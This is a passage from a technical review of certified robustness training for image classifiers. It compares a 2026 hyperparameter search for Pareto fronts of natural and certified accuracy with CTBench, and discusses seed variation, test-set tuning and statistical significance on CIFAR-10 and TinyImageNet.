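Method A's front illustrates the expected improvement in step 4. A new network with 80% natural and 62% certified accuracy would add nothing, because A already has one. A network with 82% and 60% would add a rectangle of 2 by 4 percentage points, an area of 0.0008. If the models assigned equal probability to these two outcomes, the expected improvement would be 0.0004. The real models predict a continuous range of outcomes, so a setting can score well either because it will probably help a little or because it might help a lot.

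Without limits, the search could use many trials on networks that resemble adversarially trained ones, with high natural accuracy and hardly any certificates. Kaulen and colleagues therefore set minimums of 60% natural and 40% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 40% and 25% at 8/255, and 20% and 15% on TinyImageNet.

The search ranges aren't entirely neutral. Kaulen and colleagues write that the ranges include all values from earlier work, but the range for λ stops at 0.5, and Mao and colleagues had chosen 0.7 for SABR on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The search also allowed a weight on the natural loss after warm-up for IBP and CROWN-IBP, but not for SABR or MTL-IBP. In CTBench, such a weight had helped the newer methods at small radii.

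### Results compared with CTBench

For each method, Kaulen and colleagues picked networks from the front that were close to or better than the earlier results. This table shows their choices for the comparison with CTBench, with natural accuracy first:

| Benchmark | Method | CTBench | 2026 search | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% | +1.69 / 0.00 |
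| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% | +8.73 / +3.83 |
| | SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% | +2.29 / +0.83 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% | +1.05 / +0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% | +2.47 / +0.07 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% | +4.22 / +1.82 |
| | SABR | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% | +3.35 / −1.08 |
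| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% | −0.10 / −0.14 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% | +5.35 / +1.78 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% | +2.38 / +0.06 |
| | SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% | +11.52 / +6.46 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% | +3.78 / +2.94 |

In 10 of the 12 cases, the new network dominates the one from CTBench. Some of the gains are small, and Kaulen and colleagues treat only differences of more than 0.5 points as significant. The fronts also somewhat overstate accuracy, because the search chose settings by their results on the test images and trained each network only once.

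CROWN-IBP's gain at 2/255 is far above that threshold. In CTBench, MTL-IBP led CROWN-IBP by 11.22 points in natural accuracy and 7.30 points in certified accuracy. The search reduced these leads to 3.54 and 3.60 points. Not all of the gain comes from tuning, because Kaulen and colleagues ran CROWN-IBP without loss fusion on CIFAR-10, which they had found generally worked better.

SABR had been even more undertuned on TinyImageNet. Its original paper reported 28.85% natural and 20.46% certified accuracy, while one of the new networks reaches 40.61% and 28.86%. SABR had fallen behind CROWN-IBP in CTBench, but its best certified accuracy is now 6.66 points higher.

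A comparison with CTBench only partly supports the claim by Kaulen and colleagues, in a summary for the ICML 2026 conference, that earlier evaluations underestimated older methods in particular. Averaged over the three benchmarks, SABR gained the most, with 5.72 points in natural accuracy and 2.07 in certified accuracy. The gains were 5.11 and 1.90 points for CROWN-IBP, 3.17 and 0.62 for IBP, and 1.58 and 0.98 for MTL-IBP. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy grew from 7.91 to about 9 points.

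### Where each method does best

The two ends of each front show which trade-offs a method can reach:

| Benchmark | Method | Highest natural accuracy | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26% / 54.29% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49% / 54.13% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| | SABR | 83.10% / 60.03% | 79.90% / 64.49% |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54% / 62.82% | 79.10% / 64.61% |
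| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20% / 28.33% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43% / 28.72% | 49.73% / 34.78% |
| | SABR | 59.12% / 28.68% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82% / 32.55% | 51.87% / 35.74% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24% / 20.79% | 31.92% / 21.82% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38% / 20.71% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| | SABR | 42.27% / 23.13% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80% / 30.45% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

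At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. The networks on it with the highest natural accuracy were trained with IBP and CROWN-IBP, while SABR and MTL-IBP do better where certified accuracy is higher. IBP has a larger hypervolume than MTL-IBP at this radius, about 0.215 compared with 0.209, when calculated from the fully verified networks that Kaulen and colleagues list. IBP's lead comes from networks with more than 59% natural accuracy, which MTL-IBP's front doesn't include.

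SABR might do better at 8/255 with a wider search. Its most certifiable network uses λ = 0.5, the largest value the search allowed. That network's certified accuracy is 34.96%, below the 35.34% that CTBench reached with λ = 0.7.

At the two smaller radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP are on the combined front. Kaulen and colleagues describe them as complementary, with SABR better for natural accuracy and MTL-IBP better for certified accuracy. At 2/255, the evidence supports only the claim about SABR. One SABR network reaches 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy, both higher than MTL-IBP's 81.54% and 62.82%. MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is 0.12 points above SABR's, which is well within the variation between training runs.

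On TinyImageNet the difference is clearer, since MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is 1.81 points higher than SABR's. But MTL-IBP's front has only two networks, which are almost identical and both use the lower limit of α, 0.001. Smaller values of α might have produced networks with higher natural accuracy, as SABR did.

Later results also weaken the case for complementarity. At 2/255, a standard CNN7 trained with MTL-IBP, from the 2026 verification competition, dominates every network on both Pareto fronts, so the search didn't find the best trade-offs MTL-IBP can achieve.

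The combined fronts also leave out methods from outside the study. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, none of the networks listed from the fronts dominates De Palma's best CC-Dist network. On TinyImageNet, another of De Palma's methods has a natural accuracy almost two points above SABR's highest.

Kaulen and colleagues also tested CC-IBP and Exp-IBP, two methods closely related to MTL-IBP, on CIFAR-10 with fast verifiers. At 2/255, CC-IBP did better than MTL-IBP at high natural accuracy and worse at high certified accuracy, and Exp-IBP was slightly worse than both. At 8/255, MTL-IBP dominated the other two by small margins.

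### The price of natural accuracy

The fronts show how much certified accuracy a user has to give up for higher natural accuracy. On SABR's front at 2/255, raising natural accuracy from 79.90% to 81.96% lowers certified accuracy by only 0.38 points, but gaining another 1.14 points of natural accuracy lowers it by a further 4.08 points. On MTL-IBP's front, raising natural accuracy from 79.87% to 81.54% lowers certified accuracy by 1.72 points.

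Because the trade-off between natural and certified accuracy varies so much, comparisons of single networks can be hard to interpret. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) introduces AD-CERT, which learns from the predictions of an adversarially trained network, whereas CC-Dist learns from such a network's internal activations. In the same experimental setup, CC-Dist's natural accuracy was on average 1.69 points higher than AD-CERT's, and its certified accuracy was 3.52 points lower.

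The paper concludes that CC-Dist has the worse trade-off. However, neither method dominates on these averages, and two networks on SABR's front can differ by a similar amount. A different value of CC-Dist's trade-off parameter might remove much of the gap. Comparing the fronts of both methods would show whether AD-CERT is better or just puts more weight on certification.

### Which settings matter most

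Kaulen and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in predicted accuracy was due to each setting. For SABR and MTL-IBP, the trade-off parameters λ and α were very important on every benchmark. The training radius and the attack settings often mattered too, especially the factor that scales the attack's radius.

These settings interact, as the MTL-IBP networks with the highest certified accuracy on TinyImageNet show:

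| Setting | CTBench | 2026 search |
|---|---|---|
| IBP weight α | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Training radius | 1/255 | 1.295/255 |
| Factor for the attack radius | 1 | 2.28 |

CTBench's α was at the top of its range, but the better network has larger radii and an α 50 times smaller. The smaller α probably suffices because a larger training radius makes the IBP loss much higher, so even a small weight keeps the network verifiable. Mao and colleagues kept both radii fixed on TinyImageNet, so their search could not have found this combination.

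In IBP, the trade-off parameter is κ, the weight on the natural loss. At 2/255, κ at the end of ramp-up was about 0.18 for the network with the highest certified accuracy and about 0.89 for the one with the highest natural accuracy. Published IBP results mostly used a final κ of zero, so they did not show how much natural accuracy the method could reach.

### Does the fast verification pick the right networks?

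The search never runs αβ-CROWN on most of the networks it trains, so its results depend on how well the fast verifiers predict the final certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues checked this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the fast and complete verifiers rank the networks in the same order and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The number of networks is in brackets:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
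|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.74 (11) | 1.00 (13) | 0.62 (9) |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.85 (10) | 1.00 (8) | 0.70 (5) |
| SABR | 0.67 (11) | 0.84 (12) | 0.39 (7) |
| MTL-IBP | 0.33 (10) | 0.98 (12) | 1.00 (2) |

The average correlation is 0.76, but it includes the value for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, which comes from only two networks and so had to be 1 or −1. The fast verifiers work well at 8/255, where branch and bound adds few certificates. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's correlation of 0.33 over ten networks is too weak to rule out chance.

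Because the correlations are low, the search may discard a network with loose bounds even though branch and bound could certify it on many images. MTL-IBP and SABR depend most on branch and bound at small radii, so their fronts are probably the most underestimated. This would bias the comparison in favour of IBP and CROWN-IBP.

Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that the check is incomplete, since it covers only networks already on the front. Correlations over all trials might well be higher, because the full set includes many clearly bad networks that any verifier would rank low. They consider complete verification of every trial infeasible and argue from the search's good results that the fast verifiers capture the most important differences. Those results show that the search can find better networks than earlier tuning did, but not that it works equally well for all four methods.

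### Changing only the trade-off parameter

A much simpler way to get a front is to vary only the trade-off parameter of a well-tuned configuration. Kaulen and colleagues tested this for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 with 20 values of α between 0.000001 and 1, keeping De Palma and colleagues' published values for all other settings.

The simple method came close to the full search with 20 training runs instead of 300. At 8/255 the two fronts were comparable, and at 2/255 the search found some better networks. That advantage may be overstated, because Kaulen and colleagues compared the fronts with CROWN, one of the fast verifiers the search had used to optimise certified accuracy, while De Palma and colleagues had tuned their settings for branch and bound.

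Kaulen and colleagues reply that the simple method needs a good starting configuration, which takes expertise and computing time to find. Their search doesn't need one, so researchers can apply it directly to a new method or dataset. It also works for methods without an explicit parameter for balancing adversarial and certified losses. The experiment covered only MTL-IBP. SABR on TinyImageNet would probably have given a different result, because its published configuration was so far from the best that changing λ alone might not have been enough.

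### Checking the code

Better results could also come from better code rather than better settings. To test this, Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations on CIFAR-10 in their own library, RWTH Aachen University's *CTRAIN*. The clearest comparisons are for IBP and MTL-IBP, where both the published and the new certified accuracies come from fast verifiers:

| Radius | Method | Published: natural / certified | CTRAIN: natural / certified |
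|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 67.35% / 53.21% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 51.35% | 80.04% / 50.09% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 48.04% / 33.63% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 34.64% | 54.34% / 32.33% |

Kaulen and colleagues call the differences negligible, although MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at 8/255 is 2.31 points lower in CTRAIN. Certified accuracy is lower in CTRAIN in three of the four cases and only 0.36 points higher in the fourth, so the new code doesn't explain the gains from the search, but it may explain why the search rarely improved certified accuracy at 8/255.

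Another possible reason is the batch size. The search used batches of 512 images to make full use of the GPUs, while earlier work on CIFAR-10 usually used 128. Kaulen and colleagues had found in preliminary experiments that larger batches made certified training worse.

### Computing cost

The listed times for the four methods on the three main benchmarks add up to about 14,700 hours, or 20 months on a single H100 GPU. The search took three quarters of the time on TinyImageNet, while complete verification took more than four fifths on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

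Kaulen and colleagues reply that their 300 trials per method are comparable to the up to 250 evaluations in CTBench. They also tested smaller search budgets. After 50 of the 100 trials in each run, the fronts were usually close to their final form. On TinyImageNet, however, SABR's hypervolume rose by another 9% in the second half while MTL-IBP's rose by 1%, which reduced MTL-IBP's lead from 9% to 1%. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend shortening the verification time limit before cutting trials, because a shorter limit changes the fronts less.

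A group that can't run the full search could at least vary the trade-off parameter of a well-tuned configuration to check whether a new method's lead depends on the chosen setting.

### The CTRAIN library and the released networks

The MIT-licensed library CTRAIN makes it easier to repeat the comparison or add a new method. It connects training to attacks, fast verifiers and αβ-CROWN. Its earlier documentation, from RWTH Aachen University, listed six certified training methods and a general-purpose tuning tool. Version 1.0.0, from October 2026, also includes CC-IBP, Exp-IBP, CC-Dist and a built-in function that searches for a Pareto front.

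A user chooses a method, a network, a radius, the number of trials and the minimum accuracies. The function returns the settings and accuracies of every network on the front it finds. RWTH Aachen University's example runs 100 trials with one seed and tunes on images held out from the training set. To repeat the 2026 study's full procedure, a user would have to run the function with three seeds, merge the fronts and verify the selected networks with αβ-CROWN.

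Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos also released the 145 trained networks on their final fronts, including those from the experiments with other architectures, as *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* (2026). A file lists each network's accuracies and experimental details, with a checksum to confirm the download is intact. Researchers can therefore compare a new method with complete fronts without retraining these networks, or run them all through a newer verifier.

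## Random seeds, test-set tuning and statistical error

The 2026 search for Pareto fronts trained each network once and chose settings by their results on the test images. Both practices are common in certified training, and both let chance into the reported numbers. Three kinds of error matter:

- **Seed variation.** Training again with the same settings but a different random seed produces a network with a slightly different accuracy.
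- **Sampling error.** The same network would score slightly differently on another set of test images.
- **Selection.** The best of many runs usually owes part of its score to luck, so it tends to do worse when repeated.

### How precise a test is

If the test images are a random sample of n images and the true share of certifiable images is p, the standard error of the measured share is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

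For a certified accuracy of 64%, this gives:

| Test images | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.48 points | 63.1% to 64.9% |
| 500 | 2.1 points | 59.8% to 68.2% |
| 100 | 4.8 points | 54.6% to 73.4% |

The error is smaller when nearly all images have the same outcome. For 94% on MNIST it is 0.24 points.

Papers test their networks on the same images, which allows a more precise comparison than separate test sets would. If two networks were tested on separate sets of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 0.48, or 0.68 points. When the images are the same, only those that exactly one of the networks certifies affect the difference. If there are u such images, the standard error of the difference is about √u images.

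For example, De Palma's first CC-Dist network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 certifies 110 more images than the first CC-IBP network. With separate test sets, this lead would be 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If the two networks disagree on 1,000 of the images in their shared test set, the standard error is about 32 images and the lead is 3.5 standard errors. They would disagree on about 4,600 images if their successes were independent, but the real number is probably much lower, since Mao and colleagues found that certified networks tend to fail on the same images.

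A lead of d images exceeds two standard errors only if the two networks disagree on fewer than d²/4 images. In CTBench, MTL-IBP leads STAPS by 20 images at 2/255, which exceeds two standard errors only if the networks disagree on fewer than 100 images, or 1% of the test set. MTL-IBP's lead of 842 images over IBP would exceed two standard errors even if the networks disagreed on every image.

A results table doesn't show how often two networks disagree. Publishing a list of the images each network certifies could solve this. Even then, a statistical test would compare only two particular networks, and another seed might give a different result for the same methods.

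### The first 500 images

Verifying adversarially trained networks takes so long that De Palma compared them with CC-Dist networks on only the first 500 images of each test set. The same CC-Dist networks also have results for all images:

| Benchmark | First 500 images | All images | Standard error for 500 random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.4% | 64.60% | 2.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.8% | 35.52% | 2.1 points |
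| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 32.6% | 27.88% | 2.0 points |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 5.6% | 13.96% | 1.6 points |

On ImageNet64, the subset gives less than half the true figure. The gap is more than five standard errors, which a random sample would produce less than once in a million tries.

The most likely explanation is that the files list the images class by class. TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 both have 50 evaluation images per class, so the first 500 would cover only ten classes. If certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points across classes, the average over ten classes would have a standard error of 15/√10, or nearly 5 points. CIFAR-10 mixes its classes, which would explain why its first 500 images give almost the same result as the full set.

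De Palma's own comparison is still fair because both networks were tested on the same images. On TinyImageNet, the CC-Dist network certified 32.6% of them and the adversarially trained network 17.4%. But copying the 32.6% into another table would be misleading. It would put CC-Dist almost two points above the best MTL-IBP network from the 2026 search, which has 30.67% on the full set, when CC-Dist is actually 2.8 points below it. De Palma also estimated verification times from the first 500 images, so the estimates for the two larger datasets may be off too.

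A random subset avoids this problem, and researchers can compare their results later if they publish the list of images.

### How much results vary between seeds

The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the training images, their random crops and flips, and the starting points of attacks. Kaulen and colleagues point out that training twice with the same seed can still give noticeably different results, because GPU computations can vary.

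The most careful measurements come from De Palma, who trained CC-IBP and CC-Dist six times on each benchmark. The table gives average certified accuracy with 95% confidence intervals:

| Benchmark | CC-IBP | CC-Dist | Lead of CC-Dist, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 63.51 ± 0.25% | 64.43 ± 0.24% | 0.92 points (0.62 to 1.22) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.89 ± 0.39% | 35.05 ± 0.50% | 0.16 points (−0.39 to 0.71) |
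| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.45 ± 0.24% | 27.61 ± 0.21% | 1.16 points (0.88 to 1.44) |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 13.56 ± 0.15% | 14.12 ± 0.19% | 0.56 points (0.35 to 0.77) |

The last column is calculated from the published intervals, assuming they use Student's t distribution, the usual choice for so few runs. CC-Dist's lead is clearly larger than seed variation on three benchmarks but not on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

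De Palma also ran SABR and MTL-IBP four times each, with and without the penalty that distinguishes CC-Dist from CC-IBP. At radius 8/255, the average certified accuracies of all six methods lie between 34.89% and 35.16%. This 0.27-point range is smaller than any one method's margin of error, so the experiments don't support ranking the methods by certified accuracy at this radius.

A single run can differ from the average of several. The first CC-Dist network at 8/255, which De Palma used for the comparison with published results, reached 35.52%, while the other five averaged 34.96%. The 35.55% listed earlier for a CC-Dist variant also comes from a single run, and De Palma warns that more seeds could change the conclusions about these variants.

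De Palma counts an improvement as significant only if the two confidence intervals don't overlap. This is stricter than requiring the confidence interval for the difference to exclude zero. On TinyImageNet, IBP-R averages 25.95 ± 0.66% without the penalty and 27.02 ± 0.59% with it. These intervals overlap slightly, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 to 1.7 points.

Under the same assumption about the intervals, the standard deviation between De Palma's runs ranges from about 0.1 to 0.5 points, depending on the method and benchmark. Mao and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.37 points for MTL-IBP at 2/255, which is within this range, but an estimate from three seeds is very uncertain. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true value could be between 0.2 and 2.3 points.

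Kaulen and colleagues based their 0.5-point threshold on the largest standard deviation they observed over three seeds. This threshold is low for comparing single runs. Single runs of two equally good methods will differ by more than 0.5 points almost half the time if both methods have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and about 8% of the time if both have a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

Seed intervals also leave out other sources of error. De Palma's MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 average 63.21 ± 0.13%, while those in CTBench average 64.00%. The interval applies to one configuration in one codebase and doesn't include the effect of tuning it differently. It also excludes sampling error, because researchers test every network on the same 10,000 images, however many seeds they use.

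### A spread of 29 points

Le and Cao report far greater seed variation. They trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten on a NASA dataset of Martian surface images, where the task is to detect frost. Within each dataset, the networks differed only in their seeds. αβ-CROWN then tried to certify the first 100 test images for each network, with five minutes per image:

| Dataset | Radius | Average certified | Standard deviation |
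|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The natural accuracy of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. Le and Cao compare the spread in certified accuracy with the largest improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, including those that introduced CROWN-IBP and SABR. The improvements range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers reports confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that such results are probably unconvincing.

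This conclusion doesn't follow, because their networks had only ordinary training. Nothing in that training controls how tight the verifier's bounds are, so the tightness can vary widely between seeds. The chosen radii also lie where certified accuracy drops steeply. On MNIST, the average falls by 59 points as the radius grows from 0.006 to 0.008. A network that resists perturbations only 0.001 larger than another can therefore have a certified accuracy about 30 points higher.

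With certified training, certified accuracy falls much more slowly as the test radius grows. For the CROWN-IBP network that Zhang and colleagues trained at 0.4, raising the test radius from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered certified accuracy by less than 3 points. An increase of 0.001 in that range lowers it by about 0.03 points, roughly a thousandth as much as for Le and Cao's networks. A gain in certified training should be compared with the spread between certified networks, which is at most about half a point in De Palma's experiments.

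The small number of images adds an error of at most 5 points on MNIST, which is too little to explain the spread there. On the Mars images, it could account for much of the spread for most radii.

Le and Cao also checked whether seeds that do well on some images do well on others. They split the 100 images into halves and correlated the networks' results on the two. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97, but on the Mars images it fell as low as 0.31. They take this as evidence that choosing the best seed may not give a network that does better on unseen data.

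The Mars result is weak evidence either way. With 50 images in each half, sampling error alone can lower the correlation considerably. With only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8. Le and Cao's advice to report confidence intervals is still sound, even though their figures overstate the problem for certified training.

### The best of many runs

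Suppose that several runs are equally good on average and their results follow a normal distribution. The best of them will exceed the average by an amount that grows with the number of runs:

| Number of runs | Expected excess of the best run | With a standard deviation of 0.2 points | With a standard deviation of 0.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 standard deviations | 0.17 points | 0.34 points |
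| 10 | 1.54 standard deviations | 0.31 points | 0.62 points |
| 100 | 2.51 standard deviations | 0.50 points | 1.00 points |

Earlier papers reported the best of three seeds, while CTBench used only one. This gives the earlier figures an advantage of perhaps 0.2 to 0.4 points, so CTBench's improvements over them are probably slightly larger than they appear.

The Pareto fronts have the opposite bias. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the configurations from their fronts for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with three seeds each, and the averages no longer formed a front because some configurations dominated others. They explain that "lucky" configurations can get onto a front while better but unlucky ones are left off. Averaging several runs of every configuration during the search would reduce the problem, but they consider this computationally infeasible.

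A user who needs one network can legitimately train ten and keep the best, since each certificate is valid regardless of how the user chose the network. But the best network's score overstates how well that network will do on new images and how well the method usually performs.

### Tuning on the test set

Machine learning researchers normally train networks on one part of their data, choose settings on a second part, called the validation set, and use a third, the test set, only for the final result. In certified training, researchers commonly choose settings on the same images they report results for, so the chosen settings may suit those images by chance. Repeating the training with new seeds removes the luck of a single run but not this advantage.

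De Palma openly tuned on the evaluation images and gives fairness as the reason. Earlier papers had done the same, so a new method tuned on a validation set would be at a disadvantage in the same table. If every method gets the same advantage, the ranking may still be right even though all the numbers are too high.

But the advantage grows with the number of settings tried. If all 24 combinations in CTBench's IBP grid and all 144 in its TAPS grid were equally good and had random errors of 0.3 points, the best TAPS result would gain about 0.2 points more from luck than the best IBP result. The real bias is probably smaller, since the settings differ in quality and Mao and colleagues didn't try every combination.

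CC-Dist has a similar advantage over CC-IBP. CC-Dist learns from an adversarially trained network, and De Palma trained several of these and chose among them by the results of the CC-Dist networks that learned from them. CC-IBP doesn't use such a network, so its training involved no equivalent selection. Some of CC-Dist's lead may come from this extra selection, although averaging over six runs limits the effect.

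Kaulen and colleagues tested the effect of test-set tuning. They randomly held out 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images as a validation set, repeated the whole search using it, and evaluated the resulting networks on the test set. The fronts tuned on the test set dominated those tuned on the validation set for all four methods at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified training generalises.

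The direction of this result is expected, but its size is harder to interpret. Holding out 20% leaves 40,000 training images instead of 50,000. Unless the final networks were trained on all 50,000, part of the drop comes from having less training data. Retraining with the chosen settings on the full training set would remove this difference. Tuning on the test set while training on the same 40,000 images would also control for it.

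Dominance also does not show how far apart two fronts are, since a front is dominated whether it is 0.1 or 3 points worse everywhere. Testing the networks from the original fronts on images that were not used in the search would measure the overestimate more directly.

### Which gains are larger than chance

If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, a difference between two of them must exceed about 1.1 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. For a standard deviation of 0.2 points the threshold is about 0.6, and for 0.5 it is 1.4. Averages over several runs allow smaller differences to count. The table applies this to leads in certified accuracy from earlier papers, CTBench and the 2026 search:

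| Comparison | Benchmark | Lead | Larger than seed variation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP over IBP, CTBench | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8.42 points | Yes |
| MTL-IBP over IBP, CTBench | TinyImageNet | 7.91 points | Yes |
| SABR over the best earlier result | TinyImageNet | 2.59 points | Yes |
| MTL-IBP over SABR, 2026 search | TinyImageNet | 1.81 points | Probably |
| STAPS over the best earlier result | TinyImageNet | 1.70 points | Probably |
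| CC-Dist over CC-IBP, six runs each | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.92 points | Yes |
| SABR over the best earlier result | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.87 points | Unclear |
| CC-IBP over the best earlier result | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.50 points | Unclear |
| Exp-IBP over the best earlier result | TinyImageNet | 0.33 points | No |
| STAPS over the best earlier result | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.14 points | No |
| MTL-IBP over IBP, CTBench | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.13 points | No |
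| MTL-IBP over SABR, 2026 search | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.12 points | No |

A lead too large to be due to chance can still come from unequal tuning. For example, the order of SABR and CROWN-IBP on TinyImageNet reversed in CTBench and again in the 2026 search, and variation between seeds can't plausibly explain shifts that large. Careful tuning therefore matters more than extra seeds when methods differ by several points.

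Extra seeds matter most for leads of a point or less. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of δ points, a study needs about 16σ²/δ² runs per method, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ = 0.4, this is about 3 runs for a lead of 1 point, 10 for half a point and 64 for 0.2 points. An MTL-IBP run at 2/255 takes about 85 hours in CTBench, so ten runs would take about five weeks on one GPU, and 64 would take more than seven months.

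## Measurements beyond certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at one radius doesn't show whether the uncertified images are fragile or just hard to prove robust, how the network does at other radii, or how much computing time the result took. Papers can report other measurements that provide some of this information, and many need little extra work once a network is trained and verified.

### The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy

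Subtracting certified from adversarial accuracy gives the share of images for which there is neither a successful attack nor a proof. A better verifier could raise the network's certified accuracy by at most this amount. For the networks that Mao and colleagues trained for CTBench, the gaps in percentage points are:

| Benchmark | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | TAPS | STAPS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
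| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 1.88 | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

Better verifiers would help MTL-IBP most at 2/255 and IBP hardly at all. But a small gap doesn't by itself make a network good. The IBP network at 2/255 has the smallest gap in its row but the lowest certified accuracy, and a network that predicted the same class for every image would have no gap.

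The gap also depends on the attack and the verifier's time limit, so figures from different papers aren't comparable. De Palma's MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 have an average gap of 5.50 points, compared with 3.28 in CTBench. De Palma measured adversarial accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. CTBench combined PGD with MN-BaB's search for counterexamples, which is slightly stronger than AutoAttack on certified networks. CTBench also gave the verifier more time per image, and the networks had different settings.

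A large gap can leave a ranking open. In the controlled comparison of AD-CERT and CC-Dist, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports these results:

| Benchmark | Method | Adversarial accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 68.38% | 65.20% | 3.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 69.97% | 59.80% | 10.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 30.68% | 27.68% | 3.00 |
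| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 32.66% | 23.57% | 9.09 |

AD-CERT has the higher certified accuracy on both benchmarks. But if all the undecided images were robust, CC-Dist would be ahead by 1.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.98 on TinyImageNet. The experiment shows that AD-CERT's networks are easier to verify, but not that they are more robust.

The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy is also useful for tuning. When the same study lowered AD-CERT's IBP weight on TinyImageNet from 0.05 to 0.0005, certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply, as it does for SABR and MTL-IBP. Adversarial accuracy kept rising, so during the drop the network became more resistant to attacks while the verifier could prove robustness on fewer inputs. A gap that widens while certified accuracy falls therefore suggests that the IBP weight is too low.

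### Certified accuracy at several radii

A radius curve plots a network's certified accuracy against the test radius, starting from natural accuracy at radius zero. A proof for a large ball also covers every smaller ball with the same centre, so the curve never needs to rise as the radius grows. This also saves computation, because an image certified at 8/255 needs no new proof at 2/255, and an image successfully attacked at 2/255 can be skipped at 8/255, where it can't be certified. The area under the curve is the network's average certified radius.

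Curves can cross, in which case the better network depends on the radius. CTBench quotes an example from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer:

| Noise level | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy at 2/255 | Certified accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65.47% | 51.98% | 8.96% |
| 1.5 | 39.86% | 31.41% | 14.57% |

The classifier with less noise leads by more than 20 points at 2/255 but trails by almost 6 at 8/255.

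Some curves show the results of a training method rather than a single network, with a new network trained for each radius. In their study of IBP's tightness, Mao and colleagues trained small CIFAR-10 networks with PGD, SABR and IBP at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05 and tested each at its training radius. The restrictions that make interval bounds tight lowered certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255) and raised it at radii of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) and above. Such a curve is useful for choosing a method for a known radius, but it overstates what one network can do, because its results come from different networks.

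### Training and verification time

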